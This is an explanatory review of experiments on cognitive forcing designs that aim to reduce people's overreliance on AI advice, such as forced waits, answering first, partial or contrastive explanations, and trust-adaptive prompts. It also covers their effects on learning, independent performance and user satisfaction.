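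This is a better result than the one for radiologists, who became more sceptical of both right and wrong advice. Interviews with the in-person participants suggest a reason, which is that many used the wait to think about the task and compare how they and the algorithm were each arriving at an estimate. They had not been made to commit to an answer, so they had less to defend when the advice arrived. However, the improvement was weaker for bad algorithms, where overreliance is the concern. Park also compared good algorithms with bad ones, and it is easier to learn that an algorithm is generally poor than to spot a good one's occasional mistakes.

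Waiting may also change what people think of the algorithm, however they use the time. Maastricht University's *A system's response time and its psychological consequences* summarises nine studies in which 1,928 people judged predictions about matters such as sports results, sales and students' success. They thought less of an algorithm's prediction when it came slowly. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic but not human* (2020), the paper on these studies, proposes that people expect prediction to be difficult for humans but easy for algorithms, so they see slowness as a sign of effort only in humans.

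With language models, by contrast, people seem to take a delay as a sign of deliberation. Participants in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) did so even though the same model produced all the answers. In *Worth the Wait?* (2026), which appears to report the same experiment, people who waited two seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful than people who waited nine or 20 seconds did. Ratings were no higher at 20 seconds than at nine, and the delay didn't change how people used the system.

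Lower trust in a slow algorithm could reduce overreliance even if people thought no harder, and higher trust in a slow language model could increase it. Neither set of studies measured whether people accepted wrong advice, so these effects are only possibilities, but they make the results of any forcing design based on delay harder to interpret. In the meal experiment, for example, some participants may have used the 30-second wait to study the plate, while others may have concluded that the AI was slow or careful.

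### Leaving out part of the explanation

Partial explanations build the forcing step into the explanation. The system gives only some of the reasons for its recommendation, and the user has to work out the rest to judge whether the recommendation is sound. Designers hope people will engage with an incomplete argument when they would only have glanced at a complete one.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) tested partial explanations. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), who review earlier forcing designs, report that partial explanations reduced overreliance.

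That finding doesn't show whether to remove part of a full explanation that already makes an answer easy to check. Doing so could make checking harder and increase overreliance. For example, if the maze experiments had left gaps in the highlighted paths, people would have had to look for walls in those gaps themselves.

Partial explanations might still be useful where full ones persuade people without helping them check the AI's advice, as with the written rationales at MIT Solve. Leaving out part of such an explanation would make it less persuasive while removing little useful evidence.

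### Questions about the AI's plan

Asking people questions about advice is another way to make them engage with it. Ghosh and colleagues tested this on writing tasks, where the AI's output is too long to accept or reject at a glance. Many AI tools now show a step-by-step plan before they carry out a request. Users can in principle catch a misunderstanding in the plan, but a neat list of steps is also easy to approve without checking.

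The researchers gave 214 people five tasks, such as analysing reviews of an app or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, participants saw a plan and a draft based on it, both produced in advance by GPT-4o, and rated how ready the work was to use. Three of the plans contained a deliberate mistake: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant extra steps. The drafts followed these plans, including the mistakes.

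Participants then went through one of four versions of the interface before giving a second rating and writing feedback for the AI:

- **Assumptions.** They picked a step of the plan and identified what the AI must have assumed in choosing it, from a list of options or in their own words.
- **What-if.** They picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- **Both.** They answered the assumptions question, then the what-if question.
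- **No prompt.** They clicked a button to proceed.

One person interviewed in a separate session said they had skimmed a draft and didn't know where to start checking it. When the assumptions prompt sent them back to a step of the plan, they realised that the AI had assumed it had information that wasn't in the source material.

To measure overreliance, the researchers checked whether the written feedback on the three flawed plans mentioned the mistake. If it didn't, they counted the person as having accepted wrong advice. People with the assumptions prompt had the lowest rate of overreliance and people with the what-if prompt had the highest, a significant difference (p = .008). No other difference was significant, including those between each prompt and no prompt.

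The abstract nevertheless reports that the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance". The main results support only the narrower claim that overreliance was lower with the assumptions prompt than with the what-if prompt. That could be because the assumptions prompt helped, the what-if prompt did harm, or both. The comparison with no prompt would show whether the assumptions prompt helped.

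A second analysis in the appendix adds to the problem. It estimates how often each group's feedback was accurate on all five tasks, after adjusting for differences between participants and tasks. The table shows these estimates beside the order of the groups in the main results.

| Prompt | People | Accuracy in the main results | Adjusted accuracy in the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 45 | Highest | 33% |
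| Both | 59 | Second | 42% |
| None | 60 | Third | 52% |
| What-if | 50 | Lowest | 58% |

Taken at face value, the adjusted figures contradict the main claim, although the paper describes the two analyses as consistent. The odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half as high for people with the assumptions prompt as for people with no prompt (odds ratio 0.45, p = .002).

The most likely explanation is a coding mistake. The adjusted order is the exact reverse of the original, as it would be if the model had been fitted to wrong answers instead of right ones. The difference between tasks is also reversed, with people doing better on the flawed plans than on the sound ones in the adjusted model but worse in the main results.

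If that is what happened, the adjusted model would strengthen the case for the assumptions prompt, because the 33% would be an error rate, compared with 52% for people with no prompt. But a direct comparison of the same two groups in the appendix found no significant difference (p = .33), which is hard to reconcile with the p-value of .002. The model also combines missed mistakes with false alarms, so even with corrected coding it couldn't show that the prompt reduces overreliance. As published, the paper gives no reliable evidence that the assumptions prompt is better than no prompt.

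Even the difference between the two prompts is hard to interpret. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that analysing an argument suits plans better than testing a hypothesis, but the prompts also differed in how much information they gave. The assumptions prompt showed participants an assumption behind each step of the plan and a false alternative, both written by GPT-4o. The what-if prompt was a template that left participants to think of everything themselves. The extra information could have produced the difference without any change in how people reasoned.

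The group with no prompt also had reasons to look for problems, which made any benefit from prompting harder to detect. Its members rated every draft twice, had to write feedback and could earn a bonus if the feedback was good. A prompt might do more for someone who is about to send the draft to a colleague, or it might do less because that person has a reason to hurry.

Participants' opinions didn't match their results. They rated the combination of the assumptions and what-if prompts as more helpful than either prompt alone, but it did not significantly reduce overreliance compared with any other version. It also demanded more mental effort than the assumptions prompt alone. Ratings of the two single prompts didn't differ significantly, although the abstract states that people found the what-if prompt more helpful. In the interviews, 12 people tried both single prompts and the version with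 no prompt. Six preferred the assumptions prompt and four preferred the what-if prompt.

People given the assumptions prompt changed their rating of the draft more often than people with no prompt did (p = .03), although this difference was no longer significant after adjusting for differences between participants. Changing an answer can also make it worse, as it did for many of the medical students who reflected on their first diagnosis.

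## Learning, independent performance and the willingness to say "I don't know"

A person who answers correctly with an AI's help may have understood the explanation, already known the answer or copied the recommendation, and all three get the same score. Cases where the AI is wrong separate these people only partly, because someone can reject a wrong answer out of general distrust of the AI. A later test without the AI separates them better, because they can't copy its answers.

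Good results with an AI can also give a false impression of what people can do alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 people solved logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in order. They worked alone at the start and at the end. In between, two of the three groups could give up a fraction of a point to have a simulated AI reveal where one object belonged. The researchers used everyone's results from this middle phase to predict how many objects per minute they would place correctly at the end. The predictions were on average 0.22 too high for people who had asked the AI for help and 0.15 too low for people who hadn't. Those who had asked for help actually averaged 3.42 at the end, and those who hadn't averaged 3.86. People chose whether to ask for help, so this doesn't establish that the help made them worse.

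### Asking about the same fact three times

Gajos and Mamykina's experiments measured both how much an AI helped at the time and what people learned from it. Each question showed two meals and asked which contained more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. The answer depended on one nutrition fact, such as that soya beans contain more protein than most other beans. For each of eight facts, participants answered a pre-test question, an intervention question that came with some form of help, and a post-test question. The questions on the eight facts were mixed together in random order.

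Every participant received three kinds of help, each on different facts. Two involved no AI and were the same in all the experiments:

- **Minimal feedback.** After answering, people learned only whether they were right.
- **Explanation feedback.** After answering, people learned whether they were right and read a short explanation, such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat".

The third was an AI design, which changed from one experiment to the next. The AI gave the same explanations as the explanation feedback, but participants found out only at the end of the test whether their answers to these questions were right.

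Gajos and Mamykina scored improvement as normalized change, which compares a gain with the largest gain the person could have made. If *a* is the share of pre-test answers that were right and *b* is the share of later answers that were right, the score *c* is:

- *c* = (*b* − *a*) / (1 − *a*) if the person improved
- *c* = (*b* − *a*) / *a* if the person got worse
- *c* = 0 if nothing changed

Suppose someone gets one of three pre-test questions right and two of three post-test questions right. Their score is (2/3 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = 0.5, because they made half of the possible improvement. The score measures the immediate benefit of the help when *b* comes from the intervention answers, and learning when *b* comes from the post-test answers.

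Average scores can be above zero even if nobody learns anything. With two questions per test, improving from one right answer to two gives a score of 1, but dropping from two to one gives only −0.5. A person with a steady 70% chance of answering each question correctly would average about 0.08. A design therefore shows learning only if its average score is higher than that of minimal feedback.

### Three ways of giving the same explanation

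| | Immediate benefit | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1 (251 people)** | | |
| Minimal feedback | 0.167 | 0.189 |
| Explanation feedback | 0.158 | 0.325 |
| AI recommendation and explanation | 0.341 | 0.206 |
| **Experiment 2 (268 people)** | | |
| Minimal feedback | 0.110 | 0.157 |
| Explanation feedback | 0.178 | 0.354 |
| Answer first, then AI recommendation and explanation | 0.391 | 0.121 |
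| **Experiment 3 (221 people)** | | |
| Minimal feedback | 0.158 | 0.138 |
| Explanation feedback | 0.144 | 0.320 |
| AI explanation without a recommendation | 0.422 | 0.342 |

All three AI designs helped people answer the question in front of them. In the first experiment, though, seeing a recommendation and explanation together taught people no more than minimal feedback did. People learned significantly more from the same explanations when they appeared as feedback (p = .018), so the explanations themselves weren't the problem. It seems people paid little attention to the explanation when the answer was next to it. *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) reports a similar pattern in image classification, where explanations considerably improved people's performance while they worked with the AI but had no notable benefit for long-term knowledge transfer.

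In the third experiment, the AI gave only the explanation. For example, it told people that milk is a significant source of carbohydrates, but they still had to work out which meal contained more carbohydrates. They learned significantly more than with minimal feedback (p = .0007) and about as much as with explanation feedback. Gajos and Mamykina got the idea for this design from research on navigation aids. In one study, people who saw their position on a map without arrows telling them where to turn found their way as well as people who had the arrows, and learned more about the route and its surroundings.

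The researchers then repeated the third experiment with new participants, and every significant difference appeared again with a similar effect size. The paper gives the size of this second sample as 300 in one place and 270 in another, and the breakdown by gender adds up to 300.

No experiment compared two of the AI designs directly, so the lower learning score for answering first (0.121, against 0.206 for seeing everything at once) isn't evidence that answering first teaches less. The samples also differed, with mostly unpaid volunteers in the first experiment and mostly paid Mechanical Turk workers in the third. That probably doesn't explain why people learned in the third experiment, because the repeat used only volunteers and got the same result. The layout also differed. Green arrows pointed to the explanation in the third experiment and to the recommended meal in the others. Gajos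 and Mamykina think this had little effect, since people learned from explanation feedback without any arrows.

People with high need for cognition learned more from explanations without a recommendation than people with low need for cognition did (0.388 against 0.255, p = .02). The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they learned from either kind of feedback. This suggests that giving explanations alone may favour people who already enjoy thinking, although the paper doesn't report a test of whether the gap between the groups was larger with explanations alone than with feedback.

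The AI was always right in these experiments, so they could not measure overreliance. Without a recommendation, people have nothing to accept blindly, but a wrong explanation could still lead them to choose the wrong meal and teach them something false. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) tested wrong explanations by asking 160 people to identify the architectural styles of buildings. Some received correct advice with incorrect explanations, which made them worse at doing the task alone afterwards.

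That result also casts some doubt on the idea that people ignore an explanation when they have a recommendation, because a wrong explanation can teach people the wrong method only if they take it in. Perhaps people read explanations more carefully when they know little about the subject, and most people know little about architectural styles.

### Why answering first might not teach anything

Gajos and Mamykina had expected people to learn from the answer-first design, because forcing had reduced overreliance in the meal experiment. Participants did use the AI's help: their first answers were no better than their answers without AI, but improved when revised. But they didn't remember the nutrition facts any better afterwards.

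The researchers suggest, as one explanation, that answering first makes people think harder about what they already know and trust it more, without making them study the AI's explanation. The results of the meal experiment did not rule this out.

This would explain how a forcing design could reduce overreliance without any learning. It also fits the finding that veterinary radiologists who answered first followed less of the AI's advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. If this explanation is correct, answering first should help most when people know enough to be right on their own. Beginners would have little knowledge to rely on and might keep mistakes the AI could have corrected.

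The nutrition experiments can't confirm this, because they didn't test whether people would keep a correct answer when given wrong advice. Learning is also an indirect measure of attention, because a person might read that avocados are a source of fat, use that fact to check their answer, and forget it before the next question about avocados.

Committing to an answer first doesn't in itself prevent learning. People who received explanation feedback also answered first, and they learned far more in the same experiment (0.354 against 0.121). The feedback showed them whether they were right, whereas the AI's answer was an opinion they could accept or reject. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may study feedback on their own answer more carefully than optional extra information, or take an explanation more seriously when they think it comes from a human expert.

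A larger experiment on mathematics fits the first of these suggestions. Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, in *Math Education with Large Language Models*, gave 1,200 people practice problems and then tested them on new ones. Some saw only the correct answer to each practice problem, while others also saw a language model's explanation of it. The explanations improved learning, and the benefit was largest for people who had tried the problem themselves first. The participants knew that the answers they saw were correct, whereas people using AI advice at work often don't find out whether it was right until much later, if at all.

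### Explanations that address a likely mistake

Changing the explanation while keeping the recommendation can also help people learn. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) replaced the ordinary explanation, which lists the reasons for the AI's choice, with a contrastive one. A contrastive explanation gives the reasons that choice is better than a particular alternative, ideally the one the person had in mind.

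Participants chose the best of seven kinds of exercise for each of several fictional people. One was Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes exercising indoors in a group. The AI recommended pilates. The ordinary explanation was that pilates suits her fitness, goals and preferences. The contrastive explanation was that many people would choose resistance training, which may build muscle better, but that pilates does more for flexibility. It left out the ways in which the two options were equally good.

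The researchers trained a simple model to predict what people would choose, using the answers of people who had done the task without help. A second model, trained on an exercise scientist's choices, supplied the correct answers and identified where the two options differed. GPT-4 then turned those differences into sentences.

The analysis covered 628 people. Each answered five questions alone, then 14 in one of five conditions, then five more alone. The AI was right on about 71% of the questions where it gave advice. The table shows results for four of the conditions, adjusted for how well people did on the first five questions.

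| | Right answers during the main task | Accepted wrong advice | Right answers alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31% | – | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with a predicted choice | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Answer first, then contrast with own choice | 57% | 59% | 43% |

People who saw the AI's choice contrasted with a predicted one later did better without the AI than people who saw ordinary explanations (p = .02). While they had the AI's help, they were about as accurate as the other group, although the margin of error allows for a small loss. So people can learn from an AI that gives them the answer, at least over a few minutes.

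Comparing the AI's choice with an alternative may have mattered more than predicting that alternative. In the fifth condition, which contrasted the AI's choice with a random alternative, people got 41% right afterwards, compared with 47% when the alternative was a predicted choice. The difference was not quite significant (p = .09). Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise usually suits the person in some way, so it was still worth considering.

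The contrastive form can't be the whole explanation, because the nutrition experiments used contrastive explanations too. Participants chose between only two meals, so a reason for one was a reason against the other. Yet they learned nothing measurable when the AI gave a recommendation along with the explanation. Naming the alternative and admitting its advantages may help, as may using a task with more options, but no experiment has isolated these differences.

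People who answered first also did significantly better afterwards than people with no AI (p = .006), which Gajos and Mamykina did not find for their version of the design. People who answered first did not do significantly better than people who saw ordinary explanations. Comparisons with the no-AI group are less reliable because the researchers excluded people who scored below 20% from the AI groups only, and adjusting for earlier scores may not fully correct for this. The comparison between ordinary and contrastive explanations doesn't have this problem, because the exclusion applied to both groups.

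None of the contrastive designs reduced overreliance, even when people answered first. The researchers suggest that an argument against a person's own choice may be so persuasive that it cancels out the benefit of committing to that choice. Another probable reason is that when the AI was wrong, it recommended the wrong exercise people were most likely to choose anyway, and the explanation compared this with an even worse option. Some people who accepted the wrong advice would therefore have given the same answer alone. But the advice still lowered accuracy on these questions, from 29% without AI to 14% with it.

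Need for cognition made no significant difference to how much people learned from contrastive explanations, but people's willingness to consider evidence against their own beliefs, a related trait, did. When the explanations contrasted the AI's choice with the one a person was predicted to make, people who scored high on this trait got 52% right afterwards, compared with 42% for people who scored low.

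### Working alone after a few minutes with a chatbot

Two groups of experiments from 2026 examine how AI help in general affects people's own efforts. Neither directly tests cognitive forcing, because neither compares a forcing design with ordinary help.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people for three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. About half of the participants had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar while they worked through a series of problems. In the fraction experiments, GPT-5 already had each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

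| | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who had used the AI solved significantly fewer problems in all three experiments. The 16-point gap in the first experiment is the least reliable. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could pass that test by copying its answers. This rule removed 41 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it, so more people who struggled with fractions probably remained in the AI group.

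The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI was available. The gap in problems solved shrank to six points (p = .02), and the difference in skipping was no longer significant (p = .24). The evidence that AI makes people give up more easily is therefore weaker than the evidence that it makes them solve fewer problems. The evidence on giving up comes mainly from the flawed first experiment and the reading experiment, where few people in either group skipped anything.

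People who copied answers missed the practice that people without the AI got during the session, so their lower scores may reflect that rather than damage to an existing skill. The results for different kinds of use are consistent with this. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone. People who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the AI. However, participants chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in motivation.

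The puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues also suggests that practice helps. People who spent more of their time working on a puzzle before asking for help improved more, and how often they asked made no clear difference once the researchers took this into account. An answer-first design tries to require this behaviour, but it is unknown whether requiring it would have the same benefit, because the people in this experiment chose to work alone for longer.

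Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after a session of about 10 to 15 minutes, so their results don't show whether the effect lasts until the next day or grows with regular use.

### Declining to answer

Experiments on AI advice usually require participants to answer every question. In practice, people can often say they don't know, which is sensible when a mistake would have serious consequences. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this option with 3,132 people.

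Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could leave an answer blank or write that they didn't know. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, and used a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got almost all the questions wrong. Stronger models often got most of them right, so the experiments are weak evidence of how accurate current AI is.

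In the first experiment, people without AI withheld 36% of their answers, while people who could ask the AI withheld 6%. The second experiment showed participants wrong answers the model had given earlier, to rule out technical failures, and the rates were 44% without AI and 3% with it. The other three experiments also tested whether money made people more careful. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for withholding.

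| | Withheld, no AI | Withheld, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Third experiment: AI on request** | | | | |
| No money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| **Fourth experiment: AI on request, with reminders of the stakes** | | | | |
| No money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
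| **Fifth experiment: AI advice shown automatically** | | | | |
| No money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some answers they would have got right on their own. They were also much more confident. In the third experiment, with no money at stake, average confidence was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it.

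Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the AI was nearly always wrong, but participants had to decide without knowing how bad it was at these questions. Under the payment rule, answering pays off on average whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, so someone who believed the AI was right 70% of the time would reasonably use its answer instead of withholding. The experiments show that people didn't suspect the advice was poor, which is a different problem from abandoning judgement altogether. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested whether people give up "I don't know" as much when the AI is usually right.

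Money made people somewhat more careful. In the third and fourth experiments, they asked for advice less often when they could lose money, and in all three experiments they got more answers right with the AI. But people with the AI still withheld far fewer answers than people without it.

In the fourth experiment people had to request the advice, and in the fifth it appeared automatically. Comparing the two is the closest these experiments come to testing a forcing design, since having to ask for advice was one of the three forcing designs in the meal experiment. Here it seems to have made little difference to how often people withheld an answer. They withheld 2% of answers when they had to ask and 1% when they didn't, or 8% and 7% with money at stake. The comparison is rough because these were separate experiments.

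An answer-first design might do more, because people would have to decide whether they knew the answer before the AI offered one, but they could still replace "I don't know" with the AI's answer a moment later. The radiologists who answered first became less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, which gives some reason to doubt that the design would help.

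## Effort, satisfaction and selective forcing

The 30-second wait in the meal experiment added six minutes to a set of 12 questions. Someone who handled 100 AI recommendations a day would lose 50 minutes to the same wait, mostly on cases where the AI was right. Answering first takes effort as well as time, because people must work out an answer that the AI could have given them. Either step can also take away the sense of ease that made the AI attractive.

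*Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how Louise David and colleagues analyzed more than 100 studies and found that people preferred to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks. The article also says that participants in the meal experiment disliked the forcing designs, although only their complexity ratings were significantly worse.

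In questionnaires, difficulty ratings are about the task, complexity ratings are about the interface, trust ratings are about the advice, and preference ratings are about whether someone wants to use the system again. A person could find an interface awkward and still want it because it catches mistakes. In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) had 147 people treat fictional aliens by solving timed logic puzzles with an AI's help. The half who overrelied less on the AI reported more effort and pressure, but a stronger sense of choice. Both halves enjoyed the task about equally.

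Users' ratings can also change without a change in their behaviour. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists rated the same advice lower when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but relied on it just as much.

### Learning more but feeling it less

Some of the best evidence that people misjudge a demanding method comes from physics teaching. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared lectures with active classes in two introductory courses at Harvard. The researchers randomly divided the 149 participating students into two groups within each course for two class meetings. One group had an active class on static equilibrium and then a lecture on fluids, while the other covered the same topics in the same order with the formats swapped.

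Both kinds of class used the same slides, handouts and practice problems. In the lectures, the instructor solved each problem while students filled in the answers. In the active classes, students first tried each problem in small groups, and then the instructor gave them the same solution. The active format was close to an answer-first design, except that the students knew the solution was correct.

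After each class, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class", then took a 12-question test. Students in active classes scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower (both p < .001).

Deslauriers and colleagues think students took the smoothness of the lecture as a sign that they were learning, and their own struggle in the active class as a sign that they weren't. Of 17 students they interviewed, 15 found the active class disjointed and 16 found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow. Students who thought the instructor taught effectively also felt they had learned more, and once the researchers controlled for ratings of the teaching, the type of class made no significant difference to how much students felt they had learned. This is weak evidence for the explanation, because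 both ratings may just express the same satisfaction.

Deslauriers told Inside Higher Ed that the students liked the active classes and felt they had learned from them, but felt more positive about a highly polished lecture. Each student had only one class of each kind in the experiment, so the ratings reflect first reactions. In a later course, an instructor spent 20 minutes near the start explaining why active learning can feel worse than it is. By the end of the semester, 75% of students said the talk had made them feel more favourable towards active learning. There was no comparison group, so some of them might have become more favourable without the talk.

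Evidence from other studies is mixed on how general the effect is. *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports that 67.5% of students in courses with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in courses with little. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised trial, students felt they had learned more in the active sessions. The researchers suggest that medical students may judge their own learning better because they have had more education. Deslauriers and colleagues found that feelings of learning matched test scores more closely among students who already knew more physics.

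Doctors liked the SLOW checklist although it didn't measurably improve their accuracy, which is a reason to doubt that expertise makes their opinions of a forcing design more reliable than those of online volunteers. The physics experiment shows that a method can help people who think it is helping them less, but that doesn't make low ratings a sign that a forcing design works.

### Whether people keep using forcing designs

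There is very little evidence on how people respond to forcing over time. Experiments on forcing and AI advice usually last a single session, so they can't show whether people would switch a forcing step off after a week or learn to click through it without thinking. Deslauriers and colleagues cite research in which a third of instructors who tried active teaching went back to lecturing, many of them because students complained. A company might likewise remove a forcing step because users complained, even if it worked.

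In the single sessions studied in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), people sometimes had to click to see the AI's advice. Those with low need for cognition did so only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for those with high need for cognition. Many people, then, will skip advice that takes even one click to see, so they miss right advice as well as wrong advice.

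*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports that each person's rate of overreliance stayed stable throughout the session, so there is no sign that people became more or less careful with practice. But a single session is too short to rule out habituation over weeks.

Professionals might tolerate forcing better than consumers because their mistakes matter more. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist quoted by Communications of the ACM, expects this of people in medicine and law, and says consumers typically abandon systems that demand thought. The article gives no data for either claim. The evidence from professionals is limited and mixed. Doctors liked the SLOW checklist, but the veterinary radiologists who had to answer first rated the AI as less useful. Neither study measured whether participants would keep using the design by choice.

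### Forcing only when it seems needed

A system could reduce these drawbacks by adding a forcing step only when someone seems likely to accept wrong advice. For example, a 10-second pause after each of 30 recommendations would add five minutes. If the system can identify the six riskiest cases and pause only on those, it would add one minute. People may also notice a pause more if it doesn't follow every recommendation.

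The system needs a signal to tell it when to step in. Researchers have tried several.

| Signal | How the system gets it | What the system can do |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's uncertainty | From the model's confidence in its answer | Withhold a doubtful recommendation |
| The user's trust | By asking for a rating after each case | Add a pause or a counter-argument when trust is high |
| The user's need for cognition | From a short questionnaire at the start | Give the kind of help that worked best for similar people |
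| The user's tendency to overrely | From test cases with deliberately wrong advice | Withhold doubtful advice from people who accepted it |

Each signal can miss a risky case, which leaves the person unprotected, or flag a safe one, which wastes the person's time.

### Using trust as the signal

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested trust as a signal with graduates answering school science questions and doctors diagnosing written cases. Each group had 30 graduates or 20 doctors, and each person worked through 30 problems. All groups used an answer-first design with a simulated AI that showed its answer and confidence, so the experiments tested what a further step could add. After each problem, people learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

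When the AI disagreed with their first diagnosis, doctors in the study switched to 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher.

In some groups, whenever trust was above 8, the AI added a counter-explanation, which gave a reason its answer might be wrong. For example, after diagnosing a child with laryngitis, it might add that pain in the tonsil could suggest tonsillitis. In other groups, the AI added an argument for its answer whenever trust was below 5.

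The researchers report that counter-explanations at moments of high trust reduced overreliance by 10–23% and improved accuracy by 8–20%, depending on the task and the AI. Supporting explanations at moments of low trust reduced underreliance by 13–31% and improved accuracy by 10–19%. These figures cover only those moments, and the gains across all disagreements were smaller.

Showing the same explanations every time generally helped less. With an overconfident AI, people who always saw counter-explanations did worse at moments of high trust than people who never saw them. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people examine counter-explanations less closely when they see them every time. This is the closest these experiments come to evidence of habituation, but the researchers didn't measure how closely anyone read.

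They also tested pauses on the science questions. When trust was high, making people wait 10 seconds after seeing the advice reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy. When trust was low, showing "AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds before the advice didn't help. No group had to pause on every question, so the experiment can't show whether a selective pause works as well as a constant one. Pauses may also explain part of the benefit of explanations, because people who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before they could answer.

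A final experiment used the language model Llama 3.1 instead of the simulated AI, with 30 people in each of two groups. When their trust was high, people accepted 42% of the model's wrong answers if it adapted to their trust and 56% if it didn't.

Counter-explanations can themselves lower trust, which changes who reaches the high-trust moments later in the session. This weakens all these comparisons, because the people and problems compared may differ somewhat across groups.

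Users' trust is also hard to measure outside an experiment. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of inferring it from earlier events in the session. The best estimates correlated at 0.51 with users' own ratings, and none of the methods was good at identifying very high or very low trust. A real system would probably have to keep asking users how much they trust it, which would add interruptions. High trust is also sometimes justified, and if the AI is far more accurate than its user, slowing the user down may only waste time.

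### Testing people with wrong advice

Swaroop and colleagues instead measured behaviour, by giving people "probe" questions with deliberately wrong advice early in the alien task. After two easy probes, about six minutes in, they could tell with 92% accuracy whether someone belonged to the more overreliant half. Only about a quarter of the participants saw that kind of probe, which makes the figure less certain.

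The system then personalised its help. It gave overreliers the AI's answer straight away when the AI was certain and no help when it was uncertain. The others got help even then, because they were more likely to check it. In the first experiment, overreliers with personalised help scored four percentage points above the AI, while those who always saw the advice straight away scored three points below it. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = .07). Personalised help took about the same time per question (27 seconds compared with 26).

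In a second experiment, which personalised the help sooner, personalising the help again made overreliers more accurate but made little difference to the others. A hospital could not safely test doctors this way on real patients, so it would have to mix in old cases with known answers.

### Choosing the help for each decision

Buçinca and colleagues let software work out which kind of help to give. Participants had to choose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, and for each choice the software could offer:

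- no help
- an explanation without a recommendation
- a recommendation with an explanation
- a button that revealed both

The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. Each of the 64 possible situations combined the person's need for cognition, their knowledge at the start, their results so far on the topic, the topic itself and whether the AI was right. The software learned "offline", from recorded decisions rather than by experimenting on people as it went. The records came from 142 people who had received the different kinds of help largely at random.

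The reward was *r* = (1 − *λ*)*p* + *λd*, where *p* is 1 if the person answered the current question correctly and *d* is 1 if they later answered a related question correctly without help. Setting *λ* to 0 rewards only immediate accuracy, and setting it to 1 rewards only learning. The software kept a score *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each kind of help *a* in each situation *s*, and updated it from the records:

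*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α*[*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *α* controls how far each record moves the score, and *γ* controls the weight given to the best score available in the next situation, *s*′. When optimizing for immediate accuracy, the researchers set *γ* to 0, so each score moved towards how often people had been right with that help in that situation. The finished policy picks the help with the highest score.

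Two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, tested the policies. In both, people with the accuracy policy did significantly better than people who always saw a recommendation and explanation, whether their need for cognition was high or low. Some groups also achieved complementary performance. In the first experiment, people with high need for cognition were 75% accurate, compared with 71% for the AI and 59% for people alone. In the second, people with low need for cognition were 77% accurate, compared with 73% for the AI.

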